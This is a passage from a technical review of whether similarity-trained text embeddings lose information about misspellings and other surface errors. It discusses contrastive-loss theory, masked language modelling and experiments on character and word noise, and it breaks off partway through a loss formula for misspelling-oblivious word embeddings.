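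Some sentence embeddings store a surface property of the text in a single number. SONAR, a model from Meta, turns a sentence into one vector from which a decoder can rebuild the text. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that one dimension of SONAR's vectors correlated at −0.956 with the number of tokens in the text, while a typical dimension correlated at about 0.2 in absolute value. A misspelling that adds two tokens would shift that dimension slightly, but so would a longer sentence. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2026) found that some SONAR dimensions are sensitive to perturbations of the input and can indicate that decoding will go wrong. SONAR has to preserve wording to rebuild a sentence, so these results may not carry over to embeddings whose training rewards only similar meaning.

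Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vector, which is another possible sign of an error. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over each sentence and trained a classifier to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, or with a noun or verb replaced by another. Damaged sentences tended to have shorter vectors, with a correlation between damage and length of −0.32 for swapped words and −0.23 for replaced ones.

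The length of the vector was a minor clue. On swapped words, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 both with the full vectors and after Klubička and Kelleher randomised their lengths. When they kept the lengths and randomised everything else, the AUROC fell to 0.56. On replaced words, the three figures were 0.64, 0.64 and 0.53. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a program that uses it loses a little information about errors, but nearly all of it remains in the vector's direction. The 0.94 is the more important number because the classifier had no clean copy of the sentence and worked from an average over all the sentence's tokens, in which the trace of two swapped words might easily have disappeared.

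### Letters in the token vectors

All this concerns errors after the network has processed them. A separate question is whether a network that reads tokens has any information about letters at all. If the starting vector of "part" contained nothing about its spelling, the model could treat "partfcles" as an unfamiliar token sequence, but not as something that looks like "particles".

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell tokens from their starting vectors alone. On tokens it hadn't seen in training, it got 32% exactly right from RoBERTa's vectors, 33% from GPT-2's and none from random vectors. Part of this accuracy came from closely related words in the training set, since "dog" helps with "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed such words, accuracy fell to 18% for RoBERTa and 17% for GPT-2, still surprisingly high for models that never see letters.

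Larger models can do better. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained one linear probe per letter on the starting vectors of GPT-J, a generative model with six billion parameters. They picked the letter whose probe direction was closest to the token's vector, which gave the correct first letter for about 98.7% of tokens. When they removed the correct letter's direction from the vector and prompted GPT-J for the first letter, it still answered correctly for 94.5% of tokens, so the model must store the information in more than one direction. But *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract letters from the token vectors in its experiments, which required a non-linear one.

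These probes tested the fixed vectors of existing tokens, before any layer had processed them, and included no misspelt words. They show that a model learns a good deal about spelling from training on prediction alone, presumably because letters help to predict rhymes, inflections, abbreviations and typos. No probe of this kind has tested whether a model uses this knowledge to compare the letters of "partfcles" with those of "particles".

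## Why similarity training could reward ignoring surface form

Cao and colleagues attribute smoothing to similarity training. Plain BERT was not trained this way, but most embedding models in use today were, so the explanation could hold for them even if it is wrong for BERT. Theory supports the idea that similarity training makes embeddings retain less information about surface form, but the argument is much stronger for wording than for spelling.

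### The contrastive loss

The usual loss is InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced it as a classification task, in which the model has to pick the one true match out of $N$ samples. Gao and colleagues use this version for text $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(h_i,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

$h_i$ is the vector of the text and $h_i^+$ is the vector of its match. The matches of the other texts in the batch serve as wrong answers. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and the loss is its negative logarithm.

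Suppose a batch has 64 texts, the temperature is 0.05, and all 63 non-matches have a cosine of 0.5 with the text. If the true match also has a cosine of 0.5, the loss is 4.16. At 0.8 it drops to 0.15, and at 0.95 to 0.008. Training therefore strongly rewards bringing matches closer together than non-matches, but adds very little reward for making them identical.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss rewards when the number of wrong answers grows without limit. For an encoder $f$ that produces vectors of length 1, the loss (minus a constant that depends only on the number of wrong answers) approaches

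$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a matching pair and $x^-$ is a random text. The left term, alignment, is smallest when matching texts have exactly the same vector. The right term, uniformity, is smallest when the vectors of all texts spread evenly over the sphere, if the encoder can achieve that.

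The alignment term penalises any feature that differs between matching texts, and the uniformity term rewards any feature that helps tell texts apart, whether or not that feature relates to meaning. If both texts in a pair are in capital letters, capitalisation is as good a feature as topic.

### Content, style and the choice of pairs

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that hidden variables generate each observation, $x=f(c,s)$, and that its match comes from the same $c$ with a changed $s$. They call $c$ content and $s$ style, meaning only that the members of a pair always share $c$ and may differ in $s$.

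Their encoder $g$ outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the match and the entropy $H$ measures how widely the outputs spread. The two parts correspond to alignment and uniformity. Any encoder that reaches the minimum keeps all the content, up to an invertible re-coding, and drops all the style. An output that depended on style would differ between some matching texts and raise the first part. Among outputs that depend only on content, discarding some of it would lower the entropy.

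The proof requires $f$ to be smooth and invertible, the hidden variables to be continuous with practically every combination of their values possible, and every style variable to change in some pairs. It also describes the best possible encoder with unlimited data. Text doesn't meet these conditions because letters and words are discrete, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to hold more broadly.

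Their experiments show two ways an encoder can retain style. When the encoder had more outputs than there were content variables, it used the spare ones for style, because that raised the entropy. An embedding of 768 numbers may also have spare outputs, but nobody knows how many numbers are needed to represent meaning. The encoder also retains style that depends on content. In simulations, its output explained 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent and 80% when content influenced style. Typos are probably more common in text messages than in contracts, so even a vector that recorded only the topic would carry some information about the likely spelling.

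Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfoNCE* that all hidden variables instead change between the items in real pairs, some a little and some a lot, and that the standard loss loses information about those that change most. They gave the loss a learnable weight for each dimension, which recovered more of the lost information from images but lowered classification accuracy. On this view, similarity training should make embeddings lose much more information about word choice, which varies a lot between paraphrases, than about topic.

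Changing how the pairs are made can reverse which information the encoder keeps. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs by distorting the colours of images, the encoder's output explained 61% of the variation in an object's position and 1% of the variation in the background's colour. When they made pairs by cropping the images, it explained 9% of the variation in position and 100% of the variation in background colour.

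Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on tasks such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Several of the best models were trained with a contrastive loss on pairs of texts by the same author. If an author always writes "definately", the error appears in both texts and the loss rewards the model for keeping it.

Every masked language model in the comparison beat every embedding model trained for meaning. In one test, a simple classifier used a text's vector to predict which of five levels each linguistic feature of the text fell into, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 58% of the time with vectors from RoBERTa and 55% with BERT, against 49% and 46% with two well-known models trained for similarity of meaning. This fits the theory, but the models differ in more than their last stage of training, and two generative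 models without any similarity training scored only 43% and 46%.

### How a detector could lose the signal

Suppose an embedding of length 1 consists of a part for meaning and a perpendicular part for surface form, and that meaning takes up a share $a^2$ of its squared length. Two texts with the same meaning and unrelated form then have

$$\cos(u,v)=a^2,\qquad \lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2a^2.$$

If training raises $a^2$ from 0.5 to 0.95, their squared distance falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

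A detector that looks for unusual distances also has to cope with normal variation in meaning. Take a harmless text with the usual form but a slightly different topic, so that its meaning part has a cosine of 0.8 with that of a stored text:

| Squared distance from the stored text | $a^2=0.5$ | $a^2=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, unrelated form | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Slightly different meaning, same form | 0.2 | 0.38 |

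Before training, the odd form scores five times as high as the harmless change of topic. Afterwards it scores about a quarter as high as the change of topic, so a detector like TokenCore would flag the harmless text instead. The form part still has a length of about 0.22, so a classifier using the right direction could find it, and only the perfect encoder of the theorem would remove it completely.

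Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, ran an experiment similar to this example. A language model rewrote each of about 83,000 texts in another style with the same facts, and also produced a near-copy with one fact changed. Adeola then trained a small embedding model to place each original closer to its rewrite than to its near-copy. On a separate collection of texts in several styles, the average cosine between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96, so the squared distance fell from 0.42 to 0.09.

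Part of that comes from training moving the vectors closer together in general, rather than from indifference to style. In another test, the average cosine between contradictory sentences also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80. If all distances shrank by the same factor, a detector that ranks texts by distance would perform just as well.

Before this training, the model was an ordinary general-purpose embedding model, and it placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.6% of cases. In one example, changing "magnesium" to "beryllium" moved the embedding less than rewording the sentence did. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of this result, but the near-copy was also closer on average among the least expanded rewrites. Similarity training therefore doesn't make an ordinary embedding model ignore surface form.

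### Matching texts rarely differ in spelling

For similarity training to teach a model to ignore misspellings, it needs pairs in which only one text has an error. Most training pairs are not like that. The sentence pairs used to train supervised SimCSE share only 39% of their words, compared with 55% to 60% in collections of paraphrases and duplicate questions. These pairs strongly reward the model for ignoring word choice, and they gave the best results of the datasets that Gao and colleagues tried.

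But both sentences are normally spelt correctly. Because spelling hardly varies in the data, alignment does not train the model to ignore misspellings, and uniformity does not train it to represent them. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* also notes that the contrastive loss rewards invariance only at the level of sentences and does not require robustness to character noise. The trained model's handling of "contelders" is therefore a side effect of training.

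That side effect could lower or raise sensitivity to typos. A model that has learned to rely on the gist of a sentence may be less sensitive to any single bad word. But uniformity spreads the vectors out, which can magnify small differences. Suppose that before training, unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.85, and a sentence and its misspelt copy have a cosine of 0.95. Measured by one minus the cosine, the copy is a third as far from the original as an unrelated sentence is. If training lowers the cosine of unrelated sentences to 0.10 and the copy stays a third as far away, its cosine falls to 0.70. The typo would seem to matter much more, although its effect relative to other differences is the same. Any comparison of cosines before and after similarity training has to allow for this change in scale.

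The unsupervised version of SimCSE rewards ignoring spelling errors even less. It feeds the same text through the network twice, with a random tenth of its internal values switched off each time, and treats the two resulting vectors as a match. Any typo in the text appears in both passes, so in von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms it is content, and it helps to distinguish the text from the others in the batch. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a surface difference to the pairs by deleting one word, but the rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 82.5 to 75.9, perhaps because a missing word often changes the meaning.

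Real training pairs of search queries and web pages probably include misspelt queries matched with correctly spelt pages, and those would reward some tolerance of errors. Developers can also add such pairs on purpose.

The loss applies to one vector per sentence, while TokenCore and its successors deal with single words. SimCSE uses the vector of BERT's summary token, so its loss never directly compares the vectors of the other tokens. Training could therefore remove all trace of a typo from the summary vector but leave it in the vectors of the misspelled word.

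### Masked language modelling as the cause

If BERT's vectors smooth over errors, the likelier cause is masked language modelling.

Of the tokens that BERT has to predict in training, a tenth appear as random ones and another tenth appear unchanged. So whenever one of these positions shows an ordinary token instead of a blank, that token is wrong about half the time, and the model has to decide how far to trust it. If the context gives the visible token a probability $p$, and the random tokens come evenly from the vocabulary of 30,000, then the probability that the visible token is the original is roughly

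$$\frac{p}{p+1/30{,}000}.$$

When BERT is trained to predict a token that is visible in the input, a token with a 1% chance in its context has a 99.7% probability of being the original, and the model should predict that same token. For a token with a chance of one in three million, the probability is 1%, and the model should rely on the context instead. A stray fragment such as the "tel" in "con + tel + ders" is probably closer to the second case. An ideal BERT would therefore give "tel" a vector that predicts a more fitting token, which is a kind of smoothing without similarity training. Devlin and colleagues similarly say that the model has to keep "a distributional contextual representation" of every token because it can't identify which words are replacements.

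I find this a more plausible source of smoothing in BERT than similarity training, but it has weaknesses. Random replacements affect only 1.5% of tokens. Each one swaps a single token for another, so the best guess for "tel" is a different fragment that fits between "con" and "ders", and the model may never recover "contenders". Devlin and colleagues also left some of the chosen tokens unchanged to pull the vectors towards the word present.

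BERT's training loss scores only its predictions. To discount a token that doesn't fit, the network first has to detect the mismatch, and training doesn't reward erasing that information afterwards. This would explain why Li, Zhu and colleagues could identify wrong inflections so reliably from BERT's vectors in 2021.

The formula also predicts the wrong pattern of detection scores. If the context gave the "is" in "I is tired" even a one-in-a-thousand chance, an ideal BERT would assign a 97% probability to the word being original and would leave it unchanged. It should smooth over gibberish much more. But the best detectors find gibberish easily and struggle with grammatical errors, although the number of word pieces may explain part of their success on gibberish.

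### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen to one encoder before and after further training:

| Cause of smoothing | Plain BERT | After training on correctly spelt paraphrases | After training on clean and misspelt copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity training weakens all surface form | Little smoothing | Strong smoothing of wording and spelling | Strong smoothing |
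| Similarity training weakens only what differs within pairs | Little smoothing | Strong smoothing of wording, little change for spelling | Strong smoothing of the kinds of error in the pairs |
| Masked language modelling favours words that fit | Smoothing already, most where the context is informative | Little change for spelling | More smoothing, as the pairs now reward it |

The smoothing claim requires the top row to be true of embedding models in general and the bottom row to be true of the BERT results. The theory favours the middle row, because the loss depends only on differences that occur in the training pairs.

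If random replacements in masked language modelling teach encoders to smooth over errors, then encoders that saw more of them in training should smooth more, which is easy to test. Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT in which random tokens filled anywhere from none to all of the chosen positions. Accuracy on a sentence inference test stayed between 83.6% and 84.4%, so one could vary the share of random tokens widely and still have usable models to compare. Devlin and colleagues did not measure how this share affected the vectors of misspelt words.

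## What experiments show about similarity training and character noise

Qian and colleagues describe pretrained language models as "mainly optimized for semantic representation rather than anomaly sensitivity". On this view, an embedding that captures meaning better reveals less about errors. A direct test would measure how well an encoder compares meanings, and how well a detector finds misspelt words, before and after similarity training. Existing experiments cover only parts of this. In the largest, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (August 2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong measured how quickly embeddings lose quality as text gets noisier, but they did not test whether a detector could find the errors.

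### Nine embedding models on noisy text

Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models with 23 to 335 million parameters, all trained for similarity. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and human similarity ratings for a set of sentence pairs. They corrupted the text at 13 noise levels up to 50%, either deleting whole words or replacing letters with random ones, and calculated the percentage of its clean-text score that each model kept, so a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 keeps 75%.

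They summarised each model's decline by fitting the curve

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}=A\,e^{-k\varepsilon}+(1-A),$$

where $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the score at noise level $\varepsilon$, $k$ is the decay rate and $A$ is the share of the score that noise can destroy. $A$ was about 1 for all nine models, so only $k$ distinguishes them. With a $k$ of 1.5 the score halves at a noise level of 46%, and with a $k$ of 8.4 it halves at 8%.

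| | Words deleted | Letters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Score kept at 10% noise | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Decay rate $k$ | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Spread between models | 2.2% | 14.2% |

(The spread is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise levels.)

When words were missing, the nine models declined almost identically, although their networks differ. Wrong letters caused much larger losses, which also varied more between models. Keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped letters also affected the models differently, with spreads of 10% to 20%. In a search test where only the query was noisy, the models kept 56% to 77% of their quality at 10% character noise and 92% to 97% at 10% word noise.

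The fitted rates are only approximate. Tao and colleagues trained a BERT model whose fitted $k$ of 8.4 implies that it keeps 43% of its score at 10% character noise, but they measured 52%. The measured shares are therefore safer to use at low noise levels.

The two columns are hard to compare directly because 10% character noise damages about 41% of five-letter words. On the word-noise curve, deleting 41% of the words would leave about 54% of the score. Replacing letters left 51% to 63%, so a misspelt word seems to help these models little more than a missing one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of a misspelling, because character noise damages 57% of eight-letter words but only 19% of two-letter words, and long words tend to carry more of the meaning. Still, a model that gave "contelders" nearly the same vector as "contenders" should have kept far more than 63%, so similarity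 training clearly hadn't taught the models to ignore misspellings at this noise level.

### Eight encoders before and after training

The nine models were already trained, so we can't tell from them what the training changed. To find out, Tao and colleagues gave the same short similarity training to eight pretrained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. They used the contrastive loss on 50,000 pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other.

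| Spread between the eight encoders | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Letters replaced | 29.7% | 13.0% |

Before similarity training, the encoders' decay rates under word noise ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Afterwards they ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, the same range as the nine finished models, which other teams had trained on other data. So similarity training made the encoders respond alike to missing words, and all of them lost quality more slowly. For BERT, this took only about 200 training steps. A change that quick more likely comes from rearranging what the network already represents than from learning anything new about words.

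Under character noise the encoders became more alike too, but only partly. The spread says nothing about whether they became more or less sensitive to wrong letters, since eight models can agree and all be bad. The decay rates of individual models are more informative:

| Model | Similarity training | Decay rate under character noise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | no | 12.9 |
| BERT, larger version | no | 24.2 |
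| RoBERTa | no | 28.8 |
| Nine embedding models | yes | 5.7–8.7 |

The study's best evidence for a trade-off is that similarity training on sentence pairs that are normally spelt correctly appears to make embeddings less sensitive to wrong letters, as we would expect if the training weakened all information about surface form. For the smaller BERT, the rate fell from 12.9 to 8.4.

But each rate is relative to the model's own clean score, and plain BERT is bad at this task. If a plain model scores 0.20 on clean text and 0.10 on noisy text, while a trained one scores 0.80 and 0.45, the plain model keeps 50% of its score and the trained one 56%. The trained model looks more robust, although it lost more than three times as many points. Tao and colleagues show that this problem doesn't affect the nine embedding models, whose clean scores all lie between 0.80 and 0.88, but they didn't check the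 plain models. For BERT and RoBERTa, they also used the summary vector, which needs further training before it represents a sentence well, and noise can easily disrupt a ranking that was already weak.

A more direct measure would compare the distance between a text and its noisy copy with the distance between unrelated texts, before and after training. Tao and colleagues computed cosines between clean and noisy text, but used them only to calculate how much of the variation depends on the choice of model (14% under word noise and 60% under character noise).

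Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines whether a model joins the common word-noise curve. E5-Mistral, with seven billion parameters, stays off the curve, and they count it among the models that never had similarity training. However, their list of models describes its training as contrastive. If the list is right, similarity training doesn't bring every model onto the curve.

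### How much the tokenizer explains

Tao and colleagues attribute the gap between word noise and character noise to how the tokenizer re-splits misspelt words. At equal noise levels, character noise changed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as word noise. The difference is smaller for a single edit, where a wrong letter changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

Token changes aren't equally harmful, though. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, a word edit moved the vector about three times as far as a character edit. The figures for single edits seem to leave room for only a little of this gap to come from the network repairing misspelt words. A wrong letter changes two to three times as many tokens as a deleted word, so if the two did equal damage, the damage per changed token would already be two to three times as large for the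 deleted word.

Models that share a tokenizer differ less from each other under character noise. The spread is 5.6% among the MiniLM models and 8.6% among those built on BERT, compared with 14.2% across all nine models. However, only two of the nine are MiniLM models, and they are closely related, so they may agree for other reasons.

Tao and colleagues also corrupted letters in blocks instead of one at a time, keeping the total number of wrong letters the same. As the blocks grew from 1 letter to 12, the number of changed tokens halved and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. Longer blocks also damage fewer words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changed tokens from the effect of fewer damaged words.

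The number of changed tokens also does not predict which model degrades most. GTR-T5, an embedding model built on T5, has the lowest decay rate of the nine models, even though its tokenizer had the most token changes under character noise of the five measured. Some tokenizers may produce pieces that are easier to interpret, or T5's original training may have prepared it better for broken words.

The strongest evidence for the tokenizer's role comes from CANINE, an encoder that takes single characters as input instead of word pieces. Tao and colleagues trained it for similarity with the same loss and training pairs as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the other three kept 49% to 55%. Under word noise, all four kept 85% to 90%. Similarity training can't explain the difference under character noise, since it was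 the same for all four models. But CANINE's pretraining also differed, so character input may not account for all of it.

CANINE also weakens the case for a trade-off. It was the least sensitive to wrong letters, as smoothing predicts for a model that has lost the error, but it is the only one of the four models that receives every letter as input. A model can handle a misspelt word well because its input preserves the exact misspelling.

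### Training on misspelt copies

In theory, a contrastively trained encoder will ignore misspellings if the two texts in a training pair differ in spelling. Tao and colleagues tested this on two BERT models trained with the same contrastive loss. For one, they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean text and a copy containing character noise.

With the noisy pairs, BERT kept 59% of its score at 10% character noise, up from 52%, and the decay rate fell from 8.4 to 6.2. A mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered the rate to 5.8. Scores on clean text fell only slightly. Training with character noise helped only against character noise, which fits the prediction that the loss removes only the differences that occur in the pairs.

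The gain is modest, given that half the training pairs rewarded the model for ignoring wrong letters. It closes less than half of the gap to CANINE, which was trained without misspelt pairs. The training may have been too short, or a network that receives "con + tel + ders" may be unable to fully reconstruct the word, whatever the loss rewards.

If there is a trade-off anywhere, it should appear in this model, because its training rewards giving clean and misspelt text the same vector. Tao and colleagues measured only the quality of the model's similarity scores. Running an error detector on the vectors from both BERT models would show whether errors are harder to detect in those from the model trained on noisy pairs.

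### Models without similarity training

Tao and colleagues also tested 18 generative models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They measured how much noise changed each model's next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69. The models again varied less under word noise (a spread of 2.0%) than under character noise (4.8%). None of them had undergone contrastive training, so the difference between the two kinds of noise isn't limited to embedding models.

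Larger models did not have lower divergence. At 10% character noise, it was 0.32 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters and 0.36 for the instruction-tuned versions with 32 and 72 billion. The seven-billion version without instruction tuning had a divergence of 0.27. In the experiments on definitions and exam questions, by contrast, larger models usually coped better with typos. The divergence counts any change in the prediction, including sensible ones, so a model that detects messy text and predicts more typos will have a high divergence even if it has interpreted the text correctly.

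Further training on noisy text cut the average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, though the two averages come from different sets of models (six and nine). Training on text with missing words cut it by the same amount as training on text with wrong letters. This suggests that the models mostly became less sensitive to damaged text in general and learned little about spelling.

The effect on complete tasks was larger when the text was very noisy. With 30% of the letters wrong, including noisy examples in instruction tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on news topics from 46% to 59%, and a larger one's accuracy on film review sentiment from 55% to 74%. Tao and colleagues' statement that accuracy on clean text stayed within a point of the baseline holds for these two cases, but in the other two combinations of model and task it fell from 90% to 87% and from 76% to 72%.

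### A trade-off in the opposite direction

The benchmark *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, September 2025) compared five commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Voyage with simple measures of text overlap. The embeddings were better at predicting which summaries people prefer and at grouping documents by topic, but they did worse on two tests of how similarity responds to changes in a text.

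In the robustness test, Goel and colleagues changed long documents in three superficial ways, by capitalising letters at random, deleting every tenth character, or replacing vowels with digits, as in "t3xt". They also shuffled the sentences or the words to alter the meaning. A good measure should place the superficially changed copies closest to the original, a summary of the document next, and the shuffled versions last. The embedding models scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1, and the best overlap measure, which counts the letter edits between two texts, scored 0.333.

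The score is hard to interpret, so it doesn't clearly show that embeddings can hardly tell a typo from a change of meaning. The main text defines it as the share of documents for which the whole ranking is correct, but the appendix defines it as the average over three comparisons (damaged copies against summary, damaged copies against shuffled versions, and summary against shuffled versions). Many scores are close to one third, which is what the average would be if one comparison were always right and the other two always wrong. The expected ranking is also debatable. A document with its sentences in a different order still contains all its information, so it isn't obviously wrong for an embedding to place it closer to the original than a short summary.

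The clearest result comes from OpenAI's smaller model, which scored 0.011. If the score is the average of the three comparisons, the model got each one right for at most about 3% of documents, so for nearly every document, at least one of the copies with superficial damage ended up further from the original than a summary did. The damage was heavy, since replacing four vowels with digits changes most English words, but the model was still very far from smoothing over it.

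The same model was also the best of the five at grouping documents by topic, which Goel and colleagues present as an extreme case of a trade-off. The smoothing claim implies the opposite, that models better at capturing meaning should be less disturbed by surface noise. But five models are too few to establish a pattern, and among the three in the middle, the ones that grouped documents better were also more robust. The benchmark also doesn't include versions of these models from before similarity training, so it can't show what that training contributed.

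The other test concerns the amount of text. Goel and colleagues inserted filler text into documents or removed parts of them, and checked whether similarity fell along an expected curve. For a change of size $p$, as a proportion of the original length, the expected similarity is

$$1-\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The best embedding models scored 0.794, behind the 0.905 of Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The gap is partly built into the test, because its formula for inserted text is the Jaccard similarity. For example, if a document has 100 distinct words and someone adds 50 new ones, the formula and Jaccard both give 100/150, or 0.67. Jaccard therefore averaged 0.96 on inserted text, where no embedding model averaged above 0.77. On removed text, where the formula matches Jaccard less closely, Cohere's model averaged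 0.87 and Jaccard 0.85. The test measures whether a similarity score follows one particular curve, and it contains no spelling errors, so it isn't evidence for or against smoothing.

### A cosine of 0.962

The result that seems to support smoothing most strongly comes from *Brittlebench*, a study of how small changes to a question affect a model's answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard tests with typos, merged or split words, extra spaces, added quotation marks and similar edits. To check that the edits preserved meaning, they embedded the original and altered questions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent embedding model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962.

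The average covers every kind of edit except paraphrases, and many of those edits barely change the text. Nine kinds of edit with a cosine of 0.98 and typos with a cosine of 0.80 would give the same average, 0.962. Romanou and colleagues describe the similarities as consistently high across the types of edit, so typos probably didn't score that low, but the average doesn't show how far they moved the vectors. It also lacks a baseline, such as the model's average cosine between two unrelated exam questions.

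Language models lost accuracy on the edited text despite the high cosine. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 from 2025, on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful of the word-level edits, which include typos, lowered each model's accuracy by an average of 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points. Paraphrases lowered it by about one point or less for most models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by using more standard language. The tested models didn't produce the embeddings, so these results can't show what the embedding model preserved, but they are consistent with the idea that training teaches models to disregard a change in wording more thoroughly than a change in spelling.

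### Word order

The smoothing claim holds up better for another surface property. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) propose a distance for measuring how closely generated text resembles human writing. It compares two collections of texts using the last-layer vectors of all their tokens. To choose a network to supply the vectors, they took 5,000 clean web documents as a reference and gradually corrupted another 5,000 by shuffling some of the words.

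Shuffling only 1% of the words raised the squared distance based on GPT-2 Large 46% above its value for two clean collections. The distance rose by only 2% with GTE, 3% with BGE and 6% with E5, three encoders made for text embedding. Kornhardt and colleagues conclude that models optimised for text embedding may be comparatively insensitive to the small local changes that the distance should detect, though they note that these encoders do respond to stronger damage.

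This supports a trade-off, at least for word order. It also agrees with the theory, since sentences with the same meaning often differ in word order, and the contrastive loss rewards a model for ignoring that difference. The result may not carry over to misspellings, because spelling rarely differs within such pairs and because shuffling leaves every word, and therefore most of the tokens, intact.

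The comparison also does not isolate similarity training. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so one misplaced word can change the vectors of all the tokens after it, and the encoders differ from it in size and training data. Reading direction is probably not the whole explanation. Kornhardt and colleagues tried Dream, a language model that reads in both directions, and its distance rose about as much with shuffled words as with inserted ones. A test of BERT itself is missing. BGE and E5 are built on BERT-type networks, so if plain BERT reacted to 1% shuffling as weakly as they do, similarity training would not be the cause.

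NeoBERT, a modernised BERT trained mainly on masked language modelling, suggests that an encoder can respond poorly to surface damage without being trained mainly on similarity. Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker between words in its input. As the number of markers rose from 20% to 50% of the number of words, the distance from clean text fell by about 6%, even though the text was more damaged.

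Their distance also compares whole collections of documents. Two misplaced words per document might hardly move the average of 5,000 documents and still be easy for a classifier to find in any one of them. Similarly, shuffled sentences barely moved MiniLM's vectors, but Shinde's network could often pick them out.

### Anomaly detection with similarity-trained models

In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi ran anomaly detectors on embeddings and found that similarity-trained models are well suited to the task. They attribute this partly to the geometry of the models' vectors. Similarity training spreads the vectors out, which should help a distance-based detector regardless of the type of anomaly.

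This contradicts the idea of a general trade-off between capturing meaning and detecting abnormal text. It agrees with the results on email spam, where a nearest-neighbour detector did much better with MiniLM than with plain BERT. But most of the tests were classification tasks recast as anomaly detection. For example, questions to a bank about lost cards might count as normal and questions about exchange rates as anomalous. The anomalies are correctly spelt texts from a different category, so a model could do just as well on them even if it gave "contelders" exactly the same vector as "contenders".

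## Models that read characters or train on misspellings

BERT's input does not directly indicate that "contelders" and "contenders" share nine of their ten letters. To address this, some researchers give the network the letters, others train it on misspellings paired with the correct words, and a few do both.

Most of these methods are meant to smooth over spelling errors by moving a misspelt word's vector closer to that of the correct word. This helps a search engine, which should return the same results for "samallest" as for "smallest". It may make an error detector that uses the same vectors less accurate, because the detector relies on a difference between the two spellings.

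### Pulling a misspelling towards its correct form

fastText, a 2017 system from Facebook's researchers, gives each word one vector regardless of context, as word2vec does, but computes it from the word's letters. It lists every string of three to six neighbouring letters, such as "con", "onte" and "enders", and adds up their learned vectors and a vector for the whole word. "Contenders" contains 26 such strings, and "contelders" shares nine of them.

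A partial overlap may not be enough. Facebook AI (2019) gives the example of "samallest", whose six nearest neighbours in fastText do not include "smallest". Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, therefore added a second loss to fastText's own:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{fastText}}+\alpha\,\frac{|T|}{|M|}\,L_{\text{spelling}}$$

The fastText loss trains vectors to predict a word's neighbours in $T$, a Wikipedia text of 4.3 billion words. The spelling loss is computed over $M$, a list of 20 million misspellings with their corrections. The factor $|T|/|M|$, about 216, keeps the larger collection from dominating the smaller, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between meaning and spelling.

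For a misspelling $m$ of the word $e$, the spelling loss is

$$\ell\big(s(m,e)\big)+\sum_{n}\ell\big(-s(m,n)\big),\qquad \ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-x}),$$

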